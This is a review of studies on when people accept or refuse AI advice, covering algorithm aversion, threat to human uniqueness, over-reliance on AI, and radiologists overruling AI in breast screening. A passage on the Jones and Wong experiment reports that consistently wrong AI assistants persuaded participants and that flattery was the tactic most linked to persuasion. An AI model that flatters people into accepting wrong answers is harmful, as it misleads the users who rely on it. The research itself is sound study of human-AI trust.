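Most of these studies did not tell participants how good the AI was. But in an experiment in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) told 446 people that surgical robots were as accurate as surgical specialists, then asked how likely they would be to choose one kind of treatment. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness averaged 4.47 for a human surgeon, 3.85 for a surgeon assisted by AI and a robot, and 3.40 for treatment by AI alone. Intergroup anxiety accounted for about 17% of the gap between the surgeon and AI alone.

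In a second experiment, 330 people considered genetic screening. They were more willing to accept a report from a doctor who used AI results than one produced entirely by AI (4.05 against 3.63). Zhou and colleagues measured four possible reasons for the gap:

| Concern about AI | Share of the gap it accounted for |
|---|---|
| Privacy of personal data | 27% |
| Uniqueness neglect | 12.5% |
| Jobs for medical staff | 8% |
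| Symbolic threat to the group | No reliable share |

People's concerns about themselves accounted for more of the gap than their concerns about groups. However, the measure of symbolic threat was a single statement, that medical AI would threaten the country's health care system. People could easily disagree with it and still feel that machines threaten what makes humans special, so the result is weak evidence against that feeling as an explanation for the gap.

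The patients' preference for doctors may not have been a mistake either. A patient who chooses a surgeon over an equally accurate robot gives up no accuracy, and she can ask the surgeon questions. In the screening experiment, the doctor had the AI's results as well as her own training, so she might have caught an error that the AI would miss.

A better test is what people do when told that the AI is superior. The MIT Sloan School of Management reports that the researchers So, Sussman and Yang found that most people preferred human advisers to AI advisers of comparable competence, and would pay more for a human. But when the researchers described the AI as more competent than the human, people preferred the AI.

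If superiority threat usually outweighed people's interest in good advice, we would expect them to have avoided the superior AI. But choosing between two advisers is easier than giving up one's own answer. The bank's reviewer, for example, might readily choose the AI over a less accurate consultant but still refuse to believe it when it finds a flaw in code she has just approved.

### Experiments that raised a threat

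*The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Perceived Warmth and Competence of Artificial Intelligence* (Cui, Qiao and Liu, 2026) used news articles to vary realistic threat, meaning perceived threat to jobs and safety. In two studies with 178 participants each, people imagined a more or less humanlike AI partner, then read an article that either played down or stressed the danger from robots. Perceived threat was 3.15 after the reassuring article and 4.24 after the alarming one.

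| Willingness to work with the AI | Reassuring article | Alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| More humanlike AI | 5.70 | 5.69 |
| Less humanlike AI | 5.01 | 5.10 |

People who read the more alarming article felt considerably more threatened by robots than those who read the other one, but the two groups gave almost identical answers about working with AI. Each article belonged to a separate study, so people were not randomly assigned to read one or the other, and the groups, though similar, may have differed in other ways.

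In another study, Cui and colleagues measured uniqueness threat but did not vary it. That study has the same design and number of participants as Yan's Study 4, in which people who felt more threatened were less willing to work with humanlike robots. The two studies probably report the same or closely related data, so they should not count as independent evidence.

Three experiments raised the perceived threat to human identity and also measured some form of acceptance, with different results. Support for robotics research fell after Yogeeswaran and colleagues' video of a superior android. Comfort with robots in shops rose after De Freitas and colleagues' lecture on robot consciousness. Gabbiadini and colleagues' AI label had no reliable effect on intentions.

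The experiments show that people don't automatically reject a machine when they feel threatened by it. But they don't isolate the effect of the threat, because the label or video that raised it in each experiment could also have changed people's opinion of the machine in other ways.

The table compares the main studies with the four conditions for a decisive test.

| Study | Raised human uniqueness threat? | AI known to be more accurate? | Real, rewarded choice? | Comparable human? |
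|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Harari and Amir | No, self-threat | No | No | Yes, but accuracy unstated |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | Yes, through the AI label | No | No | Yes, but as a filmmaker |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | No, equally accurate | No | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues | No, realistic threat | No | No | No |

### The missing experiment

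Researchers already have the methods for a decisive test. *谁更听信AI?* (roughly, "Who is more inclined to believe AI?") measured how much weight people gave to advice from either AI or humans, and compared people by attachment style, or how secure they feel in close relationships. Its first experiment had 196 participants. An experimenter could use the same set-up but randomly assign people to read about either AI's achievements or something harmless.

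In such an experiment, the human and the AI must give equally good advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes that human and AI judgments often correlate only weakly, so people might respond differently to the two because the recommendations differ. Experimenters can avoid this by falsely labeling the advice or by selecting human advisors whose recommendations match the AI's. The paper also reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which people stated a belief, received advice labeled as human or AI, and stated their belief again. They changed their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels.

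That result is evidence against a large, general tendency to discount advice because it comes from AI. It is weaker evidence about threat, because the earlier experiment included no attempt to make people feel threatened. A threatened minority could also discount AI advice without this showing in the average, if other people gave the advice extra weight.

Paying people for correct answers may not be enough to remove a bias. Dores Cruz and colleagues measured political bias in how people reviewed an algorithm's recommendations (summarized in a meeting program, EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI*, 2026). In three experiments, participants made 115,940 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. Some saw recommendations with a systematic bias, and others did not.

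Democrats and Republicans made different errors, and the reviewers' error rates were no lower than the algorithm's. Rewarding accuracy or clarifying the instructions helped only a little, mainly among Democrats. These results show that experimenters can detect a motive from people's decisions, without relying on what people say about their trust in AI. However, the motive here was political, so the results are not evidence about human uniqueness.

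A test of human uniqueness threat that met all four conditions could use the bank analyst's fraud forecasts and have participants read an article about either AI or trees, similar to those in Santoro and Monin's experiment. The experimenter would check that the AI article raised human uniqueness threat without changing how accurate participants expected the advisor to be before they saw its record.

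Suppose the article lowers the average weight on the AI's advice from 0.5 to 0.4, while the weight on the human's advice stays at 0.5. The effect of the threat is the difference between these two changes, or 0.1. For an analyst with a typical error of 20 and a tool with a typical error of 10, the lower weight on the AI's advice would raise her expected squared error from 125 to 160. If the weight on the human's advice also fell by 0.1, the article would have made people less willing to take advice in general, and the result would not support the hypothesis.

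An effect of this size matters in practice, but it would be hard to detect. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.4, the experimenter would need about 500 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with one forecast per person. More forecasts from each person would reduce that number. The experimenter should also count how many people ignore the advice completely, because the average weight could drop from 0.5 to 0.4 if one person in five stopped listening to the AI and the others didn't change.

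## Other reasons people refuse AI advice, and why they often accept too much

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best way to check the threat hypothesis is to compare it with other explanations for the same behavior. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Military Academy, with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. We can't tell why from these figures. Someone who keeps her first answer may distrust the AI, or she may just be confident that she is right, in which case she would probably have ignored a colleague too.

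Other explanations are specific to machines, or to some of the advice they give. Each implies different circumstances in which people would refuse less often.

| Reason for refusing AI advice | When people should refuse less often |
|---|---|
| Human uniqueness threat | The AI is unlike people and does not outperform them |
| Loss of confidence after an error | They have not seen the AI make a mistake |
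| Uniqueness neglect | The advice concerns someone else, or reflects their personal circumstances |
| Resentment at being predicted | The advice is about facts, not about what they will choose |
| Favoritism toward humans | They have no human advice to compare it with |

### Losing confidence after a mistake

In their five studies of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast either how well MBA students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In most of the studies, one group first saw how a statistical model's forecasts compared with the true results, another saw how a human's did (usually their own), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

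Human forecasters always did worse than the model, making 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

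Superiority threat should reduce people's confidence in a model most when they have watched it beat them. However, people who saw only the model's forecasts, and so could not compare them with their own, had about as little confidence in the model as people who saw both (2.49 and 2.63). People who had not seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster, which is hard to explain if people generally want to believe that humans are better.

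Unrealistic expectations may have made the mistakes more disappointing. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right.

Other motives could explain some of the results. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. Participants also seemed more willing to choose the model over another person's forecasts than over their own, although this compares separate studies. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, but that would be a threat to the forecaster, not to humankind. Control may matter too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly.

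The bank's reviewer might be reluctant to follow the system's advice because its 50 mistakes lowered her confidence in it, or because its 150 successes threatened her. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing some reviewers mostly the system's mistakes and others mostly its successes, while telling everyone its overall record.

### Feeling like a special case

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use medical care from AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attributed this to uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI will overlook what is distinctive about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI care more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only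 supported a human's decision.

The threat hypothesis has trouble explaining why people accepted AI for other patients. Other patients are just as human, so a machine that diagnoses them should threaten human uniqueness just as much. Personalized care shouldn't reduce the threat either, and might even increase it by making the machine seem more like a person. The hypothesis can more easily explain why people accepted AI that supported a doctor, because a human remained in charge.

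In most of these studies, participants either believed that the AI and the human were equally accurate or could not compare their accuracy. In three studies, some participants rated their preference between a human and a more accurate AI from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher ratings favored the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed the results and found that people preferred the AI. Average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.25 when the AI was slightly more accurate and from 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much more accurate.

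People preferred a better human over a worse one even more strongly, so they still penalized AI. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni and colleagues (2020) say they never claimed that people always reject AI. They describe resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

If superiority threat caused the penalty, the penalty should grow as the AI's lead over the human grows. According to Pezzo and Beckstead, the original analysis found no such interaction. Longoni and colleagues, however, describe people as less sensitive to performance differences when a provider is automated, which would fit the threat hypothesis better.

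Patients may also prefer doctors to AI because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, attribute resistance to medical AI partly to this illusion and partly to people's sense that algorithms are a black box. A patient who realized how little she understood of her doctor's reasoning might see less reason to prefer the doctor, whatever she believed about human uniqueness.

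### Resentment at being predicted

People sometimes resist a prediction about themselves because it seems to limit their freedom to choose. Psychologists call this reactance. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested it with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. They trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict whether each participant would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

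Participants who saw their prediction were not reliably more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, but those most prone to reactance did give less than predicted. Among participants who stayed within the range, those who saw a prediction also tended to give less. Giving fell most among people whose prediction a human overseer had chosen to withhold. They had no prediction to defy, so they may have resented the overseer's decision.

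People can react this way when no AI is involved. Gorny and colleagues describe an experiment by Hannah and colleagues (1975), who told participants that a personality test had predicted which card designs they would choose. Participants defied the predictions more often when they believed the test was moderately or highly accurate than when they believed it was not very accurate.

Reactance may matter for an app that predicts its user will skip the gym, since she can prove it wrong by going. It matters less at the bank, because the reviewer can't make the code safe by defying the system.

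### Favoring humans without disliking AI

People may rate human work more highly without thinking less of AI's. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, had ten professionals from a consulting firm and ChatGPT-4 write advertisements and campaign messages, some separately and some together. Online participants who did not know who had written the texts preferred those for which ChatGPT had the final say. Knowing that a human expert had written a text without AI raised its rating, but knowing that AI was involved did not lower a text's rating. Telling participants how the texts were written narrowed ChatGPT's lead but did not reverse it.

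Raj and colleagues did find a penalty for AI authorship in creative writing, so the result may depend on what people are judging. Favoritism toward human work could also be a response to threat, since someone who feels that human standing is at risk might defend it by praising human work instead of criticizing AI's. In addition, Zhang and Gosline's participants rated texts and did not take advice.

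Including a group that receives unlabeled advice in an experiment would help separate favoritism toward humans from aversion to AI. Suppose people gave advice labeled as human a weight of 0.5 and advice labeled as AI a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0.4 for unlabeled advice would suggest favoritism toward humans, while a weight of 0.5 would suggest aversion to AI.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two further possibilities, a belief that AI is less able and a dislike of AI that has nothing to do with ability. In Antoniou's model, a person judges an answer by combining what she expects from its source with what she can see in the answer itself:

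estimated quality = (p × expectation + e × evidence) / (p + e)

Here p is the precision of her expectation and e is the precision of the evidence. Suppose she expects a quality of 7 out of 10 from human economists and 5 from AI, and the answer looks like an 8. If p and e are equal, she rates it 7.5 when she thinks a human wrote it and 6.5 when she thinks AI did. If the evidence is nine times as precise as her expectation, her ratings are 7.9 and 7.7. Clear evidence therefore nearly removes the effect of a low opinion of AI. If instead she dislikes AI and always subtracts a point for it, the gap stays at one point however clear the evidence is.

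Antoniou then asked people to judge whether human economists' and AI chatbots' answers to economics questions were correct. Participants did not systematically favor the humans, so the experiment gave no sign of either a lower opinion of AI or a dislike of it, although in principle both could exist and have opposite effects.

Competence denial only partly fits this model. It is a belief about ability, but the person has a motive to keep it, so clear evidence should change it less than the formula implies. An experimenter could test for it by showing people the same strong record for an AI and for a human, and checking whether they revise a low opinion of the AI more slowly than a low opinion of the human.

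### What a large meta-analysis leaves unexplained

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI to humans. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personalization. They call this the capability-personalization framework.

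People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 when they didn't. People may therefore accept AI for detecting fraud but resist it in therapy or job interviews (examples from MIT's *How we really judge AI*, 2025).

Results vary a lot around these averages. Qin and colleagues' supplement also gives the results after removing eight outliers. The last column of the table shows the range in which the results of about four in five comparable new studies should fall. Positive numbers mean people prefer AI.

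| How people see the task | Average preference | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalization unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalization necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personalization necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personalization unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

If the true effects in the first row follow a bell curve, about one in five such studies should find a preference for humans, even though the conditions favor AI. Chance accounts for about 6% to 34% of the variation within each row, and the rest reflects real differences between studies, such as their tasks and participants.

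Threat could explain some of this remaining variation, but so could many other things. Qin and colleagues tested 13 other factors, and none of them measured threat. The preference for AI was stronger:

- for physical robots than for algorithms without a body;
- for attitudes than for behavior;
- when different people judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both;
- in countries with low unemployment.

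The preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

The result for robots doesn't fit distinctiveness threat well, since a robot with a body is more likely than an algorithm to resemble a person. The result for unemployment fits realistic threat. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. But a difference between countries can't show that the worried people are the ones who refuse.

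Another analysis in the supplement offers a rough test of superiority threat. If people see emotion as distinctively human, they should be most averse to AI that outperforms humans at emotional tasks. Thirteen coders rated how much each of 93 decision contexts involved emotions. Where people saw AI as more capable than humans, the average preference for AI was 0.18 in the more emotional contexts and 0.07 in the less emotional ones. This is the opposite of the predicted direction, though the difference could be due to chance. The test is rough because a decision can involve emotions without requiring AI to have any emotional skill. The articles listed in the supplement also date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot.

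The framework could also hide an effect of threat. If threatened people respond by denying AI's competence, they will report that AI is less capable, and researchers using the framework will attribute their aversion to low perceived capability. To find out whether threat lowered that perception, researchers would have to compare people's opinions of an AI with its actual accuracy.

### When people prefer the algorithm

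Some people rely more on advice because it comes from a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction, although researchers in the field had predicted the opposite.

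In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it more often than they chose the human. Logg and colleagues also point out that other researchers often cite these experiments as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms.

The preference was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience. The threat hypothesis could explain both results, but so could ordinary overconfidence, which makes people discount human advice too.

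Even people who favor algorithms can use them too little. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds and gave the algorithm a weight of 0.45 would have settled on about 150, still 14 pounds too low. But she could not have known how good the advice was, so she would not necessarily have reasoned badly.

### When people accept bad advice

In other experiments, people clearly accepted too much AI advice. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes two experiments in which participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw eight pictures of targets, each marked as an ally or an enemy, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and they could change their decision.

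When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, although the researchers had warned them that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first choices to about 50% on their final ones. Human-looking robots were slightly more persuasive than box-like ones, the opposite of what we would expect from distinctiveness threat.

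The participants had seen each picture for less than a second, so they had reason to doubt their memories. They also never learned whether they had chosen correctly. The bank's reviewer can take her time and later finds out who was right, which may make her harder to sway.

In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) asked 3,132 participants six questions each that they were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and participants could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

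| Average result, without money at stake | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a: said "I don't know" | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b: said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2: said "I don't know" | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2: answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2: confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Study 4: said "I don't know" (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% |

In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers. In Study 2, people with access to AI went from answering 10% of questions correctly to 17%, still well below the 33% for people without it. When the researchers reminded participants of the money before every question in Study 3, people with AI answered "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

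Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. Someone who has often had correct answers from a chatbot might reasonably expect it to be right about the color of a uniform. Her mistake would be assuming the chatbot was as accurate about film details as about other things. The experiments also had no human advisor for comparison, so a confident stranger might have had the same effect.

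### Learning which assistant to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience corrects such assumptions. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first four discussions, the AI assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth, when it could argue for a right or a wrong answer.

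When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and those that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive. Participants could not tell from the conversation alone which assistant to trust. Flattery was the tactic that correlated most strongly with successful persuasion.

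Another experiment compared advice from AI with advice from other participants. People relied on the AI more often (83% versus 65%), and a good record increased their reliance on the AI more than on the humans. If people resented AI for being right, the increase should have been smaller for the AI. But the human advisors may have been less fluent or less convincing, and the participants had little personal stake in questions about physics and probability.

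### Awe at what AI can do

People who know less about AI are often more willing to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports this result from six studies and a comparison of 27 countries. For example, students who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments. Most people the researchers surveyed expected the opposite, and all 36 insurance executives they asked said they would market AI products to customers who knew more about AI.

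Tully and colleagues attribute the result to awe. People who don't know how AI works are more likely to find it magical when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as a sense of humor. For tasks that didn't seem to require such qualities, people who knew more about AI were instead more willing to use it.

The threat hypothesis would lead us to expect the opposite of awe at AI's seemingly human abilities. People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable and feared its effect on humanity more. They were uneasy but willing, like the people in Grundke's experiments who felt their status threatened. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, but did not test whether people could tell its good advice from bad.

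### When to expect refusal or over-acceptance

The experiments partly support a few predictions. People are likely to accept too much AI advice when they know little about the question, cannot reliably check the answer and have not seen the AI fail. They are more likely to refuse good advice when they are confident in their own answer, have watched the AI make mistakes or think their case needs personal attention. Knowing that the AI is more accurate makes refusal less likely but doesn't always prevent it.

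The role of threat is conjecture, but it may matter most when a person has already committed to an answer that draws on an ability she values as distinctively human. This might describe an editor who has spent years choosing short stories, but it doesn't describe a student asking about the color of a uniform.

The bank's reviewer is somewhere in between. She has read the code and formed an opinion, but she also gets feedback and knows the system's record. If she saw its verdict before she read the code, she might make the opposite mistake and approve a dangerous change because the system had found nothing wrong. Nobody has tested whether the order matters more for people who feel threatened. An experimenter could have some reviewers commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's, and show the AI's verdict to the others first. The experimenter could then raise human uniqueness threat in half of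 each group and count how often reviewers reject correct advice and accept incorrect advice.

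## Experts whose professional standing is at stake

Many of the experiments so far used students or members of the public, but organizations usually ask experts, like the bank's reviewer, to check AI. An expert knows enough to catch mistakes that others would miss, but she also has more to lose, because her pay and authority depend on knowing things that other people don't. In research by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters gave AI advice less weight than most people do. An expert's knowledge or her fear of losing standing could lead her to do the same, but only her knowledge would be a good reason.

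### Advisors who feel insulted

People who give advice for a living may resent AI even when it hasn't contradicted them. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. Participants read that they had advised a client who also consulted either another human advisor or an AI system. In all four experiments, they were less motivated to work with the client who had consulted AI. They also rated that client as less competent and less warm, much as Dang and Liu's participants gave lower ratings to people who asked AI for advice.

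Monash University's *Revealed* describes a scenario in which participants imagined being travel agents who had spent an hour planning a client's trip to North America. The client then booked through either another human travel agent or an AI one. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client's next trip if the client had booked through the AI. They lost the sale in both cases, so that alone doesn't explain the difference.

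Spassova and Palmeira attribute the reaction to advisors feeling insulted when a client puts them in the same category as AI, which they consider far inferior to themselves. This is a threat to professional identity, but it isn't superiority threat, because the advisors thought the AI was worse than they were. The experiments did not test whether better AI would ease the resentment. Spassova suspects it would not, since advisors' jobs are at risk and a capable AI may make them question their own worth.

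Only the first experiment used people with real advisory experience. The others asked ordinary adults, who had no professional standing to protect, to imagine working in fields such as travel, finance or nutrition. Their answers may reflect how real advisors would react, or just a low opinion of people who ask AI. The experiments also measured motivation to work with a client, which is different from accepting AI's advice. An advisor could be reluctant to work with a client and still change her recommendation if the AI had found a better flight.

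### Threatened experts who teach others to use AI

Some experts respond to the threat by becoming their workplace's authority on AI. In *Identity Reshaping in Human-AI Collaboration*, Ma, Wu and Li (2026) surveyed 323 employees of a Chinese mining group that used AI for tasks such as data analysis and safety reports. Employees rated their own performance and how far AI threatened their identity as experts, with statements such as "AI makes me feel inadequate as an expert." A month later, they reported how much they helped colleagues use AI.

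Employees who rated their own performance higher felt more threatened (a correlation of 0.30), and those who felt more threatened reported helping others more (0.37). Ma and colleagues argue that high performers lose some of their advantage when AI lets anyone do good work, and that they regain status by teaching others. However, threat accounted for only about an eighth of the association between performance and helping. People who use AI a lot may understand better what it can do, which could make them more threatened and better able to help. Ma and colleagues adjusted for how dependent people felt on AI, but not for their skill with it.

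Employees also rated how well AI suited their work, including whether its suggestions were accurate. Those who felt more threatened tended to give it higher ratings (a correlation of 0.37). If people mainly coped with the threat through competence denial, the correlation should have been negative. A more natural reading is that AI threatened these experts because they could see it was good. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether employees took AI's advice, and a mentor might spend much of her time teaching colleagues when to overrule it.

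### How far AI outperforms doctors at diagnosis

Medicine offers the best evidence on what experts do with AI advice, because researchers can often find out later who was right. AI has also recently done much better than individual medical experts on some tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. The study, published in *Science*, compared the system with physicians on simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures.

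| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

If a physician with these scores and the AI worked on the same complex cases, the physician could be the only one who was right in at most 17% of them, because the AI was right in the other 83%. At that maximum, the AI would be the only one who was right in 64%. So when exactly one of them was right, it would be the AI at least 79% of the time (64 out of 81). For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives at least 73%. The bank's system was right in 75% of its disagreements with the reviewer, so the physician would have about as much reason to defer as the reviewer does.

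The test conditions limit how far this applies to a hospital. The physicians worked alone, but a doctor with a very hard case would normally consult specialists. A simulated case also contains only what its designers put in, whereas a doctor can notice that a real patient seems confused or is hiding something. The scores also don't show how physicians would respond to the AI's diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The study should show which are more accurate with real patients, but if the assessments stay independent, it won't show whether physicians accept correct advice.

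### When breast screeners overrule AI

Breast screening provides better evidence on that question. In many European programs, two experts read each mammogram. If they disagree, others decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration or consensus discussion. When AI is involved, experts must repeatedly decide whether to accept its assessment.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a situation similar to the bank reviewer's. Radiologists at 12 German screening sites could use software that showed no alert until they had judged a mammogram unsuspicious. If the AI had classified the mammogram as highly suspicious, the software then marked the area of concern and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or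 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

These radiologists had just committed to an answer, yet they changed it about half the time when an alert indicated that they had missed something, so any hurt to their pride did not make them reject every alert. But they chose when to use the software and may have been unusually open to it. Accepting an alert also did no more than send the case to colleagues for discussion. Eisemann and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts involved women who had cancer.

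Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could count such cancers because they used mammograms from 45,602 women screened by Britain's National Health Service whose later health was known. They compared the usual pair of human readers with a pair in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. For each arrangement, pairs of experts from a group of 22 arbitrated the cases that needed it.

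The AI recommended recalling 3,124 women who turned out not to have cancer, and the experts overruled it on 2,307 of them. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. The experts were right in 96% of these decisions, although missing a cancer is usually far worse than recalling a healthy woman.

The screening program had originally found 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 came to light through symptoms before the next screening, and 52 at the next screening three years later. The main drawback of overruling the AI was therefore a lost chance to find cancers early. Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 33% of the cancers that came to light later, compared with 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8% and 6%.

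The experts also dismissed many flags from human readers, so they did not treat AI flags as uniquely untrustworthy. The table, calculated from Warren and colleagues' results, shows how often women flagged by at least one reader were not recalled.

| Flagged women who were not recalled | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer came to light later | 59% | 75% |
| No cancer | 60% | 73% |

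In both arrangements, arbitration dismissed flags for women later found to have cancer about as often as it dismissed false alarms. The experts apparently could not tell good flags from bad ones in these difficult cases, whether a human or the AI had raised them. They were stricter when AI was involved, which could reflect bias against it. But the AI also flagged more women, and many of its flags may have been less convincing.

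The AI's correct recommendations were often poorly supported. The position of the cancer was known in 84 of the cases where experts wrongly overruled the AI. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so an expert who looked there and saw nothing was right about that spot, even though the woman had cancer. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest examples of experts refusing good advice.

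The experts could also look at a woman's earlier mammograms, but the AI could not. Earlier images were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with 51% of all the cases arbitrated with AI. If a suspicious area had looked the same three years before, experts had a respectable reason to ignore the AI's flag, although in these cases it misled them.

Another screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, suggests that such information usually helps experts dismiss false alarms. The AI flagged 1,345 cases for an extra human review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, and they dismissed over half of the flags after looking at earlier images. According to a simulation, a stricter setting would have flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers. A reader who accepted the other 449 flags would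 have recalled hundreds of women to find one more cancer.

### Whether experts hold AI to a higher standard

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, compared flags from AI with those from radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened after the consensus discussion.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of flagged women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
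|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |

Radiologists recalled 46 women and found about 10 cancers for every 1,000 flags from AI alone, compared with 142 women and about 5 cancers for every 1,000 flags from one radiologist alone. Invasive cancers made up 13% of the recalls for AI flags and 3.07% of those for a single radiologist's flags, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

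Radiologists seem to have needed a flag from AI to be much more convincing before they would act on it, but these figures could also arise if they applied the same standard to flags from AI and from radiologists. Suppose AI's flags were mostly obvious false alarms plus a few obvious cancers, while radiologists' flags were mostly borderline. A fair panel would then recall few of the women flagged by AI and find cancer in many of those it recalled. To know whether the panel was too strict, researchers need to count the cancers among the flags it dismissed, which the trial's investigators planned to do after a longer follow-up.

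Randomly assigning the source of advice is a better way to detect a double standard. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each radiologist saw a first reading from either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The researchers revealed whether the first reader was human half of the time, also at random. All first readings appeared as the same kind of box on the image.

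The radiologists dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from their colleagues. The AI probably made about half of the 316 correct first readings and human readers made the rest, so the radiologists dismissed roughly 8% of the AI's. They dismissed 7 when they knew the flag came from a machine and 6 when they didn't. If they had been defending their profession, the difference should have been larger. Sossavi and colleagues suggest other causes, including subtle tumors, badly fitting boxes and distraction by false alarms elsewhere in the image.

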